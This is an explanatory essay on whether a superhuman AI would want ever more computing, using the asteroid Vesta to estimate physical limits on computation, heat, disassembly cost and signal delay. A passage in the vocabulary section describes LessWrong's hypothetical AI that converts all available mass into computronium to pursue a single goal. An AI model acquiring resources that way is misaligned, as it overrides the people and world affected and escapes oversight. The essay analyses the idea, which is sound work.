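# Would a superhuman AI need ever more computing power? The case for and against turning planets into computronium

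## What computronium is, and what the question asks

Computronium is matter arranged to be the best computer that anyone could make from that amount of matter. Nobody has made any. Since the 1990s, writers on the far future have described how an advanced civilization, or a machine far more intelligent than people, might turn asteroids, planets or whole planetary systems into computronium. The usual reasoning is that thinking takes computing, and computing takes matter and energy, so a mind that wants to think more will want more of both. Whether this holds for a mind that is already superhuman depends on what it would compute and how much it would gain by computing it.

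### From programmable matter to planet-sized computers

The idea of computronium began as a design for a machine. In 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, who worked on the physics of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, coined the term "programmable matter". An entry from the Swiss university EPFL describes it as a mass of very small computing elements spread through space, each communicating only with its nearest neighbours. "Computronium" was a name for such a material, and the word appeared in a headline in the journal *Science* in August 1991. Toffoli and Margolus wanted it for simulating physics. In nature each patch of space affects only the patches next to it, so a grid of identical cells can imitate a fluid or a crystal efficiently. The two men developed a working machine on this plan, the CAM-8, between 1987 and 1993, according to Toffoli's curriculum vitae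 (2021). It divided a simulated space evenly among simple processors, which all performed the same step at the same moment.

In *Crystalline Computation*, Margolus (1998) extended the design to the distant future, when he expected the most powerful general-purpose computers to be large crystals of identical elements, which are easier to design, build, control and test. The program would supply any irregularity a task required. The elements would also work reversibly, meaning each earlier state could be recovered from the later one, and this would in principle avoid much of the heat that ordinary computers produce. With elements the size of molecules, Margolus wrote, a small chunk of "computeronium" (his spelling) would have more memory and processing power than all the computers then in the world. He gave simulating fluid flow as an example of its use and did not mention superhuman minds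 in the passage.

They came in through the Extropians mailing list, a 1990s online forum for people who hoped technology would lift the limits on human life. When a member asked in November 1998 where the word "computronium" came from, Leitl (1998) replied by quoting Margolus's paragraph, with the word in its present spelling. The meaning has since become looser, and LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, now defines computronium as the most optimal computing device possible for a given amount of matter, whatever its design. An engineer could draw a crystal of reversible cells, but "the most optimal device possible" is only a placeholder until physics supplies a number for it.

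Computronium may not even be a coherent placeholder. The physicist Suzanne Gildert, in *Why “Computronium” is really “Unobtanium”*, argues that no arrangement of matter is best for every computation. A chip with a thousand small processors can update a thousand pixels at once, but its parallelism barely helps with a rule such as zₙ₊₁ = zₙ² + 3zₙ + 1, where each value depends on the one before. Matter that rearranged itself for each new job would use some of its time and energy to do so. The CAM-8 illustrates Gildert's point. Margolus estimated that it was 1,000 times more cost-effective than conventional supercomputers for its own kind of simulation, but it had little impact, partly because researchers had moved to methods that suited conventional hardware.

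So Gildert is right that there is no single best arrangement. This matters less for estimates of what a planet could compute, since a job big enough to occupy a planet would probably run long enough to justify a layout built for it. Her point about waiting is more serious. A larger computer can do more things at once, but it does not finish a chain of dependent steps any faster, and past a certain size it may be slower because signals have further to travel.

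That delay shaped the first designs for planet-sized machines. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg (1999) used the name "Jupiter brain", which he thought Perry Metzger had probably coined, for a computing system the size of a planet or larger, kept compact so that its parts could communicate quickly. Light takes about half a second to cross Jupiter, and the faster a processor runs, the more steps it could have completed while waiting for a signal. But a compact body has trouble getting rid of its heat, while a spread-out one cools easily but has longer delays.

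Robert Bradbury, an American computer scientist and futurist, chose the spread-out side of this trade-off. His Matrioshka brain grew out of discussions of Jupiter brains in late 1997, and he described it in a manuscript of July 1999. It consists of shells nested around a star like Russian dolls. The innermost shell computes with the star's light and gives off waste heat. Each further shell runs on the heat from the one inside it and gives off cooler heat, until the last shell is nearly as cold as the space around it. Such a machine would use the whole output of a star, but signals would take minutes or hours to cross it.

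### Two questions and some vocabulary

Sandberg argued that growth would lead civilizations to build such things. In his account, the parts of a civilization compete for limited resources, expand to fill the room available, and create new demands as they do, so information processing grows exponentially until physics or technology stops it. Because this argument rests on competition, it would apply even to a civilization of quite ordinary minds, and it gives no reason to think that any one of them becomes wiser as its hardware grows. Sandberg also set aside what he called software limits, among them the inherent difficulty of problems, the difficulty of writing correct programs and the limits on gathering information. That was reasonable for a review of physics, but those limits determine much of what a larger mind could do with its size.

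The claim that a superhuman AI would need ever more computing power therefore raises two questions. Does greater intelligence require ever more computing, so that an AI running on a planet-sized computer would plan, predict and invent noticeably better than the same AI running in a large data center? If not, might the AI still want to use the planet for other work, such as simulating worlds or running many other minds? Just as a novelist who needs no more help with writing may still want more printing presses, an AI that has no use for more intelligence could still want more hardware.

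A computer's speed is usually measured in operations per second, where an operation is one elementary step. For AI, that step is generally an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the hardware's number format. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations for training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023. The second figure is almost 10,000 times the first, a difference of about four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

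Those training figures are totals, while speed is a rate, and people who argue about planetary computers often confuse the two. Suppose a job takes 10³⁰ operations. A machine that performs 10²² operations per second finishes it in a little over three years. A machine a million times faster finishes it in 100 seconds and then sits idle. A large but fixed need therefore justifies a huge computer only if somebody is in a hurry, or if the job is so big that no smaller machine would finish in an acceptable time. Limitless growth requires a task that always has a next piece worth doing, just as there is always another digit of π. People often offer evidence that an AI would need a great deal of computing as evidence for the separate claim that it would never have enough.

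Whether more computing is worth doing depends on its marginal return, the gain from one more unit given what has already been used. The second reading of a contract catches more mistakes than the tenth. Returns are often logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing adds the same gain. For example, if going from 10 machines to 100 raises a forecaster's score by five points, going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by five more. The gain from computing C is k log₁₀ C plus a constant, where k is the gain per tenfold step, and the marginal return is k / (C ln 10). Doubling the computing already in use therefore halves the value of the next chip. A computer a billion times larger would add nine steps, or 45 points in the example. That could be a reason to build it, because the marginal return never falls to zero, or a reason not to, because nearly all of the planet would go into the last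 few points.

Which reading is right depends on what the AI wants. An agent wants a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with its other goals. A person who saves up to see the Alps wants the money instrumentally and to see the Alps terminally. Computing is nearly always an instrumental goal. LessWrong's entry begins with an AI whose only terminal goal is a mathematical calculation, such as settling the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. The AI converts all available mass to computronium to carry out the calculation. The entry extends this conclusion to many other goals on two conditions. More computing must make the AI better at achieving the goal, and the matter, time and effort that go into computronium must not be more useful to the goal if used another way. An AI that wanted to preserve the asteroids, for example,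 would not meet the second condition, because their matter serves its goal better left as it is.

People hold roughly three positions on this question. The first is that more computing is always useful, because almost any goal goes a little better with more thought, and using an idle asteroid deprives nobody of anything. The second is that an AI would soon have enough, because most problems can be solved either by a modest computer or by none, and after that the AI would be waiting for evidence from the world. The third is that it depends on the goal, because only some goals run out of things to compute.

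### Vesta, the brain and the world's AI chips

Arguments of this kind are hard to check unless they specify a particular body, and Vesta is a convenient example. It is the second most massive body in the asteroid belt, with a mass of about 2.6 × 10²⁰ kilograms and a mean radius of about 262 kilometres. It circles the Sun at 2.36 times the Earth's distance, where sunlight is about 18 per cent as strong as it is at the Earth. The Earth is some 23,000 times as massive, but Vesta would still provide roughly 30 million tonnes for each person now alive. It has no air and no known life, so one can ask what the computer would be good for without first settling whom it would harm.

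Vesta is also unusually well measured, which matters because a builder could use only the elements that are there. NASA's Dawn spacecraft orbited it in 2011 and 2012. *Dawn Explores Vesta's Chemistry* (Centauri Dreams, 2012) reported on the first five weeks of low-altitude mapping, when an instrument that detects gamma rays and neutrons measured the elements at the surface. The composition varied widely from place to place, unlike that of smaller asteroids. Vesta has a core, a mantle and a crust, so it is closer to a small planet than to a lump of rubble.

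It is useful to consider two versions of the case, one for each side of the trade-off between delay and heat. In solid Vesta, the asteroid stays in one piece and becomes a computer. In swarm Vesta, the builders take it apart and spread it as thin computing sheets in sunlight. Both versions generously assume that all of the mass computes. Science fiction writers have been more cautious. In *Azalea NaiSmith, an Asteroid Brain in the Tau Ceti system*, from the shared fictional universe Orion's Arm, most asteroid brains keep much of their mass for manufacturing, data storage or living space.

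The human brain is a familiar comparison for such a computer's speed. A common estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report's main method is to count the signals that pass through the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, each second and allow between one and a hundred operations for each signal, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Copying a particular brain in detail, rather than matching what it does, could take far more computing power.

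The other yardstick is the computing capacity of all the world's AI chips. *Largest AI Data Center*, by the research group Epoch AI, put it at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI, so the total is about 4 × 10²² operations per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that a smaller stock, 15 million H100-equivalents, draws over 10 gigawatts for the chips alone, around twice the average consumption of New York City.

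These are estimates from sales figures and specifications. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the underlying estimates have a 90 per cent interval spanning about a factor of two, and real performance can fall short of the peak. The total also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold in a year; at that pace the total would reach about 8 × 10²² by the end of 2026. The same chips' capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, on an index that also takes account of memory and the links between chips. Gildert's objection that the amount of computing depends partly on what one wants computed therefore applies to ordinary commercial hardware too.

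Dividing the March total by the central estimate for the brain gives about 40 million brains' worth of operations, with a range from 400,000 to 4 billion. The comparison is crude because it sets a chip's theoretical peak against a brain's working rate. But an error of a factor of ten or a hundred in either figure is small compared with the scale of a computer made from 2.6 × 10²⁰ kilograms of rock and metal.

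## How much a computer made from Vesta could do

The laws of physics set several very different limits on a computer made from Vesta. Quantum mechanics allows at most about 10⁷¹ operations per second. Because the computer must get rid of heat, it could erase only about 10³⁵ bits per second if Vesta stayed in one piece, or about 10⁴⁴ if the builders spread it out in sunlight. A computer that avoids erasing information could do more, but its parts would have to run slowly.

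### The quantum limit and molecular machines

A machine computes by changing from one state to a distinguishably different one, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for each change. The more energy the machine has, the shorter this minimum is. Norman Margolus, who also described the crystal of "computeronium", and the physicist Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

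The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied this theorem to a kilogram of matter. By Einstein's equation E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ, or about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, operations per second. Multiplying by Vesta's mass gives about 1.4 × 10⁷¹ operations per second. Dividing the matter among more processors would not raise the total, because each would have less energy and run more slowly.

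No solid object could come near this figure. The figure includes all the energy in the matter, and in an ordinary object nearly all of that energy is in the mass of the particles, where logic gates cannot use it. To reach the limit, the computer would have to turn its own matter into radiation. Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram, one-litre machine would then be a plasma at about a billion degrees, much like a nuclear explosion. It would also have to expel its errors as heat. Even with one error in ten billion operations, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through the machine, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

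For ordinary matter, Lloyd gave a lower figure of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. A kilogram holds roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the electrical forces between particles could flip each bit 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Sandberg noted that faster flipping would break the material, because each flip would involve more energy than a chemical bond can withstand. By Lloyd's figure, Vesta could perform about 3 × 10⁶⁰ operations per second.

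The American engineer Eric Drexler worked out more concrete designs in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. In his mechanical computers, rods of diamond-like carbon a few atoms thick slide back and forth, and the position of one rod blocks or frees another. Such rods are enough to build any logic circuit. According to Sandberg's summary, a rod switches in about a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), and molecular storage would need about ten atoms per bit, or 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. A body of Vesta's volume could hold about 4 × 10⁴⁴ bits at that density. If every bit also had its own switch, Vesta would perform about 4 × 10⁵³ switchings per second. That assumption is very generous, because switches are bulkier than storage. The builders would have to find a substitute for the carbon, since Vesta is mostly silicate rock and iron.

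But if each of those switchings erased one bit at room temperature, Vesta would have to give off about 10³³ watts, nearly three million times the Sun's output. The computer would boil away long before the speed of its components became the limit.

### Heat, and why shape matters more than mass

Ordinary logic destroys information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The other three combinations all give 0, so nobody can tell from a 0 which one went in. The missing information ends up in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, as heat. The Landauer limit, the minimum heat from erasing one bit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin (27 °C). A computer that runs for years must lose heat as fast as it produces it, and in empty space it can only do so by radiating. The maximum number of erasures per second is therefore the power the computer can radiate divided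 by the minimum energy per erasure.

Solid Vesta has a surface of about 8.6 × 10¹¹ square metres. A perfectly radiating surface gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvin this is 459 watts per square metre, or 4.0 × 10¹⁴ watts for the whole of Vesta, which is enough power for about 1.4 × 10³⁵ bit erasures per second.

That is very little for so large a body. Spread through the interior, it comes to 0.005 watts per cubic metre, compared with about 14,000 in the human brain. *Engines of Parsimony*, by the mathematician Hannah Earley (2020), showed that this is a general problem. The capacity of a computer that erases information grows with its surface area, so in a large one only the equivalent of an outer shell can compute, and the rest can at most store data. Running hotter helps somewhat, because the radiated power grows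 as T⁴ while the energy needed for each erasure grows as T. The number of erasures therefore grows as T³, and solid Vesta could erase eight times as many bits at 600 kelvin as at 300. However, molecular gears may begin to fail at about 600 kelvin, according to simulations that Sandberg cited.

Swarm Vesta has far more surface. At one kilogram per square metre, the sheets would be about a third of a millimetre thick and would cover 2.6 × 10²⁰ square metres, 300 million times the asteroid's surface. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre receives 1,361 watts, so the swarm would collect 3.5 × 10²³ watts, nearly a thousandth of the Sun's output. Sheets that radiate from both sides would settle at about 330 kelvin, and at that temperature the power allows about 1.1 × 10⁴⁴ bit erasures per second. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023)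 gives a limit of about 10⁴⁷ erasures per second for a structure that captures all the Sun's light and works at 290 kelvin. A thousandth of that is 10⁴⁴, close to the estimate for the swarm.

| | Solid Vesta | Swarm Vesta |
|---|---|---|
| Surface that loses or collects energy | 8.6 × 10¹¹ m² | 2.6 × 10²⁰ m² |
| Power | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ W | 3.5 × 10²³ W |
| Temperature | 300 K | about 330 K |
| Bit erasures per second at the Landauer limit | 1.4 × 10³⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁴⁴ |
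| Operations per second at the efficiency of an H100 chip | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10³⁶ |
| Longest one-way signal delay | 1.7 milliseconds | about 17 minutes |

The same rock and metal can thus erase about 800 million times as many bits when spread out. Adding mass helps much less. The Earth has 23,000 times the mass of Vesta, but a solid computer of the Earth's size at 300 kelvin could erase only about 600 times as many bits as solid Vesta, and around a millionth as many as swarm Vesta. Matching solid Vesta would take only about 320,000 square kilometres of sheet, roughly the area of Poland. An asteroid some 600 metres across could supply the material, so anyone able to build the sheets would not need Vesta for that much computing.

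The builders could get still more computation by moving closer to the Sun. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2023) calculated that when there is too little material to catch most of a star's light, it is best placed as close to the star as its components can survive, because the gain from stronger light outweighs the loss from running hot. At a tenth of the Earth's distance, swarm Vesta would collect 100 times as much power and each erasure would need about three times as much energy, so it would perform about 32 times as many erasures. Its temperature would be roughly 1,050 kelvin, which would destroy any present-day chip. Wright also pointed out that heat leaving as radiation carries away a third more entropy (disorder) than the simple Landauer sum assumes, which would raise the figures for both versions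 of Vesta by a third.

Computing power grows in direct proportion to mass only until the sheets capture all the Sun's light. Surrounding the Sun completely at the Earth's distance would take about 1,100 Vestas' worth of such sheets, a little less than the mass of Mercury. Beyond that, extra mass can only enlarge the sphere and let it run cooler. Wright found that the computing rate then grows as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass adds about 20 per cent. Turning more planets into computers around a single star therefore brings diminishing returns, whatever an AI would do with the computing.

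Each operation on an AI chip involves many bit erasures. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes hundreds of logic gates, most of which discard information, and real gates use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. An H100 uses about 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, more than 100 million times the minimum needed to erase a bit. Even at this 2023 level of efficiency, solid Vesta could perform 30,000 times as many operations per second as all the AI chips in the world in March 2026. If world capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match solid Vesta in about eleven years. That could not happen on Earth with such chips, because they would need 4 × 10¹⁴ watts, around twenty times humanity's present energy use. Swarm Vesta, with 25 trillion times the capacity of the world's AI chips, would be much harder to match.

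### What it would cost to take Vesta apart

Vesta's gravity is weak, so taking it apart is easier than its size suggests. Pulling apart a uniform ball of mass M and radius R takes 3GM²/5R of energy, where G is the gravitational constant. For Vesta this is about 10²⁵ joules, or 40,000 joules per kilogram, roughly enough to warm a kilogram of water by 10°C. Vesta receives about 5.3 × 10¹³ watts of sunlight, so builders using only that light, with no waste, would need some 6,000 years. The Sun emits the same amount of energy in about 0.03 seconds.

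Lifting the rock off Vesta would take less energy than any other part of the job. If the builders needed pure elements, splitting silica, a main ingredient of rock, into silicon and oxygen would take about 15 million joules per kilogram. Moving the material inwards to the Earth's distance from the Sun would require changes in speed totalling about 10 kilometres per second, which would take at least 25 million joules per kilogram unless the pressure of sunlight moved the sheets there. Altogether the conversion might take about 10²⁸ joules, a thousand times the energy needed to overcome gravity. Vesta receives that much energy from sunlight in six million years, and the Sun emits it in under half a minute.

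So the difficulty depends almost entirely on how much sunlight the builders can already collect. Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg proposed in 2013 that robots mine Mercury to make solar collectors and more robots, according to IEEE Spectrum (2024). The new collectors would power more mining, and the robots could take apart the whole planet within decades.

The same reasoning applies to Vesta. If the work began with one square kilometre of collecting sheet and the area doubled every year, the sheets would use up the whole asteroid after 48 doublings, and half of them would have been made in the final year. The pace would depend on how quickly machines could dig, refine and assemble, rather than on energy. Refining and moving a square metre of sheet takes about 40 million joules, which the sheet could supply in three or four days at the Earth's distance from the Sun, even if it put only a tenth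 of the light to use. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, so any doubling time is a guess, but even with a doubling time of ten years, the sheets would use up Vesta in about 500 years.

This makes the energy required a weak argument against planetary computers. An AI that already had such machinery would use very little energy converting Vesta compared with what the swarm would collect afterwards, so even a small benefit might justify doing it. An AI without the machinery would need thousands or millions of years to do the work.

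### Signal delay, wiring and cooling

A computer in one piece avoids the delays of a swarm but has other difficulties, which Sandberg worked through for a design he called "Zeus", a ball of diamond-like carbon 9,000 kilometres in radius, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A much larger diamond ball would collapse, because the pressure inside would overcome the bonds between its atoms. Fusion reactors outside the ball supply power, and a surrounding shield keeps out radiation and carries the radiators.

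The processing units, or nodes, of Zeus are 0.3 millimetres across. Each switches in a picosecond, a trillionth of a second, which is just long enough for light to cross it. Every node has about 100 links to others. Most links go to near neighbours and only one in a hundred goes a long way, but any node can still reach any other in a few steps.

Even these few long links take up about 2,200 times the volume of the nodes, because a typical one is thousands of kilometres long. Sandberg therefore put all the nodes in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, where they are also easiest to cool, and filled the interior with optical cable. In a ball the size of Vesta, the links would be shorter and take up about 64 times the volume of the nodes. The computing layer would still be about 1.3 kilometres thick, because the cable per node grows in step with the radius. The number of nodes in a computer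 wired this way therefore grows with its surface area, as the heat limit does.

Zeus runs at 4 kelvin, barely warmer than the space around it. The cold makes errors from heat extremely rare and lets each erasure take very little energy, but a surface at 4 kelvin radiates almost nothing. The whole planet can radiate only 10¹⁰ watts, enough for 2.6 × 10³² erasures per second. Solid Vesta at 300 kelvin could manage about 500 times as many with less than 1/30,000 of the mass. Zeus would have to do nearly all its work without erasing anything. Sandberg estimated that it would have 5 × 10³⁷ nodes and perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations per second, but a layer of the stated thickness has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes, which reduces the rate to about 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second. The true rate could be higher, since he expected each node to contain many processors.

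In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg asked how large a ball of computing material can be before it overheats. If the ball cools only by radiating from its surface, its maximum radius is 3σT⁴/P, where P is the heat produced per cubic metre. At 3,600 kelvin, near the melting point of the most heat-resistant materials, the limit is 29 centimetres for a ball that produces as much heat per cubic metre as a processor chip, and 2 kilometres for one that matches brain tissue. For quantum-dot logic, which computes with single electrons held in tiny traps, the limit is 470 metres.

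Slowing the machine down allows it to be much larger. If quantum-dot logic runs at 3 per cent of full speed, it gives off only a thousandth of the heat, and the permitted radius rises to 470 kilometres. The larger ball contains a billion times as much material, so it performs about 30 million times as many operations in total, although each part is slower. At 3,600 kelvin, this limit would seem to allow a computer made from all of Vesta. At 300 kelvin, the logic in such a computer would have to run at about 1/3,400 of full speed.

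Coolant can also carry heat out to radiators much larger than Vesta's surface. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* assumes that coolant can carry 100,000 watts per square metre of piping. At that rate, Vesta could get rid of about 200 times as much heat as by radiating from its own surface, and could perform some 3 × 10³⁷ erasures per second. It would need radiators with 200 times its surface area, so it would already be turning into a swarm.

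The post concludes that a Jupiter-sized computer would be hard to build and that asteroid-sized ones would be far easier. If Vesta's density were uniform, the pressure at its centre would be about 1,100 times that of the Earth's atmosphere at sea level, which is similar to the pressure at the bottom of the deepest ocean trench and less than a thousandth of what diamond can bear. Signals would cross a computer of Vesta's size in under two milliseconds, and it would need much less cable per processor than a Jupiter-sized one. In IEEE Spectrum, Wright said that a solid computer the size of the Earth would get too hot, and Sandberg warned that a planet-sized one might collapse under its own weight.

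### Whether one mind could use a computer this large

Some people who accept these figures still deny that a planet-sized computer would make a better mind. They argue that a mind has to bring its thoughts together and that light is too slow to do this across a planet, so a very fast mind would do better in a box a few centimetres wide. If a processor completes a step every nanosecond, a signal can travel only 30 centimetres in one step and needs 1.7 million steps to cross solid Vesta. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, sending a question to the far side of Vesta and getting an answer would seem to take about an hour. In swarm Vesta, with sheets all around the Sun, a one-way message could take more than 30 years of the mind's own time.

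The objection is right about fast minds, but a mind could be designed to run more slowly. Sandberg measured delay by the number of processing steps that pass while a signal crosses the system. For the human brain this number is about 1, because nerve cells and the signals between them are both slow. For solid Vesta it would be about 1.7 if its parts took one step per millisecond, as nerve cells do. A mind that thought at human speed could therefore fill Vesta and be almost as closely connected as a human brain, and it could consider far more at once than a person can. Sandberg put the size limit for such a mind at about 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the diameter of the Earth.

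A mind could also combine the two speeds. Sandberg pointed out that the human brain already does this, with fast low-level systems handling most perception and movement on their own and slower, higher-level systems stepping in to guide them. A larger mind could have more such layers. Small units would think very fast about local matters and send only their conclusions up to a slow top layer. A large company works somewhat like this, since its directors can run it without knowing what each employee is doing.

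How well this would work depends on how much the parts need to communicate. A million distant processors can share a problem that splits into a million separate pieces, but not a chain of dependent steps like Gildert's. A hierarchy makes delay tolerable but does not remove it, and nobody has shown that a mind with a thousand layers would be wiser than one with ten. According to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a larger computer is always better if only the total amount of computing matters, but the speed of light sets a maximum size if the parts must stay synchronized.

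Communication delays are no obstacle to a society of separate minds or to a large number of separate simulations. People in different countries live well with messages that take a while to arrive. The speed-of-light objection therefore applies mainly to building a planet-sized computer so that one AI can think better, and hardly at all to building one to run many minds or simulations at once.

### Computing without erasing

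All the heat limits so far assume that the computer erases bits. Reversible computing avoids most of this erasure by keeping enough information to undo every step. One example is the gate named after Tommaso Toffoli, who co-developed the concept of programmable matter. It takes in three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two, and no information is lost because the inputs are still there. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett proved that any computation can be done with reversible steps alone. The machine can run its program forwards, copy out the answer, and then run the program backwards to clear its working memory without erasing any bits.

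Computing still takes energy, even though there is no minimum amount per step. Fredkin and Toffoli imagined a computer of frictionless billiard balls that would run on its initial push alone. Earley recounts Bennett's calculation that even the changing gravitational pull of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) gives a general proof that any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings, reversible or not, must produce some heat.

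A reversible computer can give off less heat per operation by running more slowly. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018) describes molecular machines in which the main loss is friction in the joints. The friction is proportional to speed, so a step that takes twice as long wastes half the energy, and a slow enough machine could perform any number of operations per joule. *Back to the Future* (2018) reports a calculation by Ralph Merkle and colleagues that a gate of this kind would give off 3.9 × 10⁻²⁶ joules per operation, about 74,000 times less than the minimum for any irreversible computer. With such gates, solid Vesta's heat budget would allow 10⁴⁰ operations per second and swarm Vesta's about 9 × 10⁴⁸.

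Earley derived a limit that accounts for how much slower the parts have to run. In the type of machine she analysed, heat makes the components step forwards and backwards at random, and a small supply of energy makes forward steps more likely. The net number of forward steps per second is at most √(Pr/2kT), where P is the power, r is the total number of steps per second in both directions, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The power grows with the surface area and r with the volume, so the capacity of a reversible computer grows as √(area × volume).

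If solid Vesta consisted entirely of elements 10 nanometres across, each taking a billion steps per second, it could make about 2 × 10⁴² net steps per second at 300 kelvin. That is more than ten million times the number of bits it could erase in the same time. Each element would make only about 25 net steps per second out of its billion. If wiring took up as much room as in Sandberg's design, the total would be about an eighth as large. Swarm Vesta, with the same elements, could make at most about 5 × 10⁴⁶ net steps per second, roughly 500 times its erasure limit.

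Reversible computing therefore helps the compact machine. It reduces the advantage of a spread-out Vesta from a factor of about 800 million to about 30,000, and it makes the deep interior useful again. An AI that cared about signal delay might then keep Vesta whole and accept the remaining disadvantage.

These larger numbers rest on theorems and designs. Lloyd noted that by 2000 engineers had built reversible electronic circuits that gave off considerably less heat than conventional ones. But the far greater savings from molecular gates would require manufacturing methods that did not exist in 2018, according to *Back to the Future*, and the AI chips that Epoch AI counted in 2026 all use ordinary, irreversible logic. The Landauer figures are already optimistic for anything close to present technology, and the reversible figures indicate what physics might allow later.

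Even a perfect machine would have to erase some information. Correcting an error means erasing the record of what went wrong. Sandberg added that a computer which takes in information from an unpredictable world cannot count on being able to undo what it has learned, so it must either store every observation forever or erase some, which releases heat. An AI that used Vesta to watch and respond to events would therefore keep producing heat. One that ran a closed simulation or searched for a proof could come much closer to the reversible limit.

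## Problems that can absorb any amount of computing

Swarm Vesta could erase about 10⁴⁴ bits per second, while all the AI chips in the world could perform about 4 × 10²² operations per second in March 2026. If every erasure did the work of one operation, the swarm would be about 10²¹ times as powerful as those chips, a gain of 70 doublings. That assumption is generous, because multiplying two numbers takes hundreds of erasures, but correcting for it would remove only eight or nine doublings. How much an AI could do with the rest depends on how quickly the work a problem requires grows with the problem's size.

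### How work grows with size

Computer scientists describe this growth as a function of the problem's size, n. Reading every page in a library is linear, because twice as many pages take twice as long. Comparing every page with every other takes about n² steps, so doubling the library quadruples the work. Both are polynomial, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of n. The work can also grow exponentially. A lock with n on-off switches has 2ⁿ settings, so each new switch doubles the time to try them all.

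| Growth of the work | Example | What 10²¹ times as much computing buys |
|---|---|---|
| n | Reading every page in a library | 10²¹ times as many pages |
| n² | Comparing every pair of pages | 3 × 10¹⁰ times as many pages |
| n³ | A cheap simulation of a crystal | 10⁷ times as many electrons |
| n⁷ | An accurate simulation of a molecule | 1,000 times as many electrons |
| 2ⁿ | Trying every setting of n switches | 70 more switches |
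| n! | Trying every route through n cities | 14 more cities |

The last row is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns home. If checking a route took one operation, the world's AI chips could check every route through 29 cities in a year, and swarm Vesta could check every route through 43.

Complexity classes group problems by how quickly the time needed to solve them grows with their size. The class P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP contains those whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to take much longer. A problem is NP-hard, as the travelling salesman problem is, if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

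These classes describe how the work grows as n increases without limit, usually in the worst case. They don't specify how long a particular job takes on a particular machine. An exponential-time job can be easy if n is small, and some polynomial-time jobs are impractical, so a claim that a problem needs a planet's worth of computing has to be supported with numbers.

### Chess, Go and secret keys

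A full solution of chess would be a table giving the result of every legal position under perfect play. In *John's Chess Playground*, the programmer John Tromp estimates that there are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. He explains in a forum post, *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10⁴⁴*, that he sampled two million positions at random and, with other people's help, determined whether each could occur in a real game.

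Recording a win, a draw or a loss takes about 1.6 bits, so the table would need nearly 8 × 10⁴⁴ bits. At ten atoms per bit, Vesta could store about 4 × 10⁴⁴ bits. But many positions are equivalent, because swapping the colours of all the pieces changes only who wins, and a mirror image of the board plays the same way if neither side can castle. Storing one position from each group of four would shrink the table to about 2 × 10⁴⁴ bits, which would fill half of Vesta.

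The computer would fill in the table backwards, starting from the checkmates. If each position took 10,000 bit erasures, swarm Vesta would have enough power to finish in about 12 hours. With 2,000 steps, communication delays would add more than three weeks, because each step depends on the one before and a message can take 17 minutes to cross the swarm.

Solving chess is a rare example of a well-defined problem that would require a computer about the size of an asteroid. The result would be a perfect chess player, though ordinary computers already beat every human.

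A table of every legal Go position would be far too large to build. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the exact number of legal positions on the standard board, which is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one atom for each position would need about 10⁹⁰ universes.

Yet Tromp and Farnebäck counted all these positions on a computing cluster. They worked across the board one point at a time and tracked only the border between the filled part and the rest. Two partly filled boards with the same border can be completed in the same ways, so they don't need separate treatment. For the full board, there were at most about 363 billion kinds of border to track. The number of possibilities in a problem is therefore a poor guide to the work it requires, because someone may find a way to handle enormous numbers of them together.

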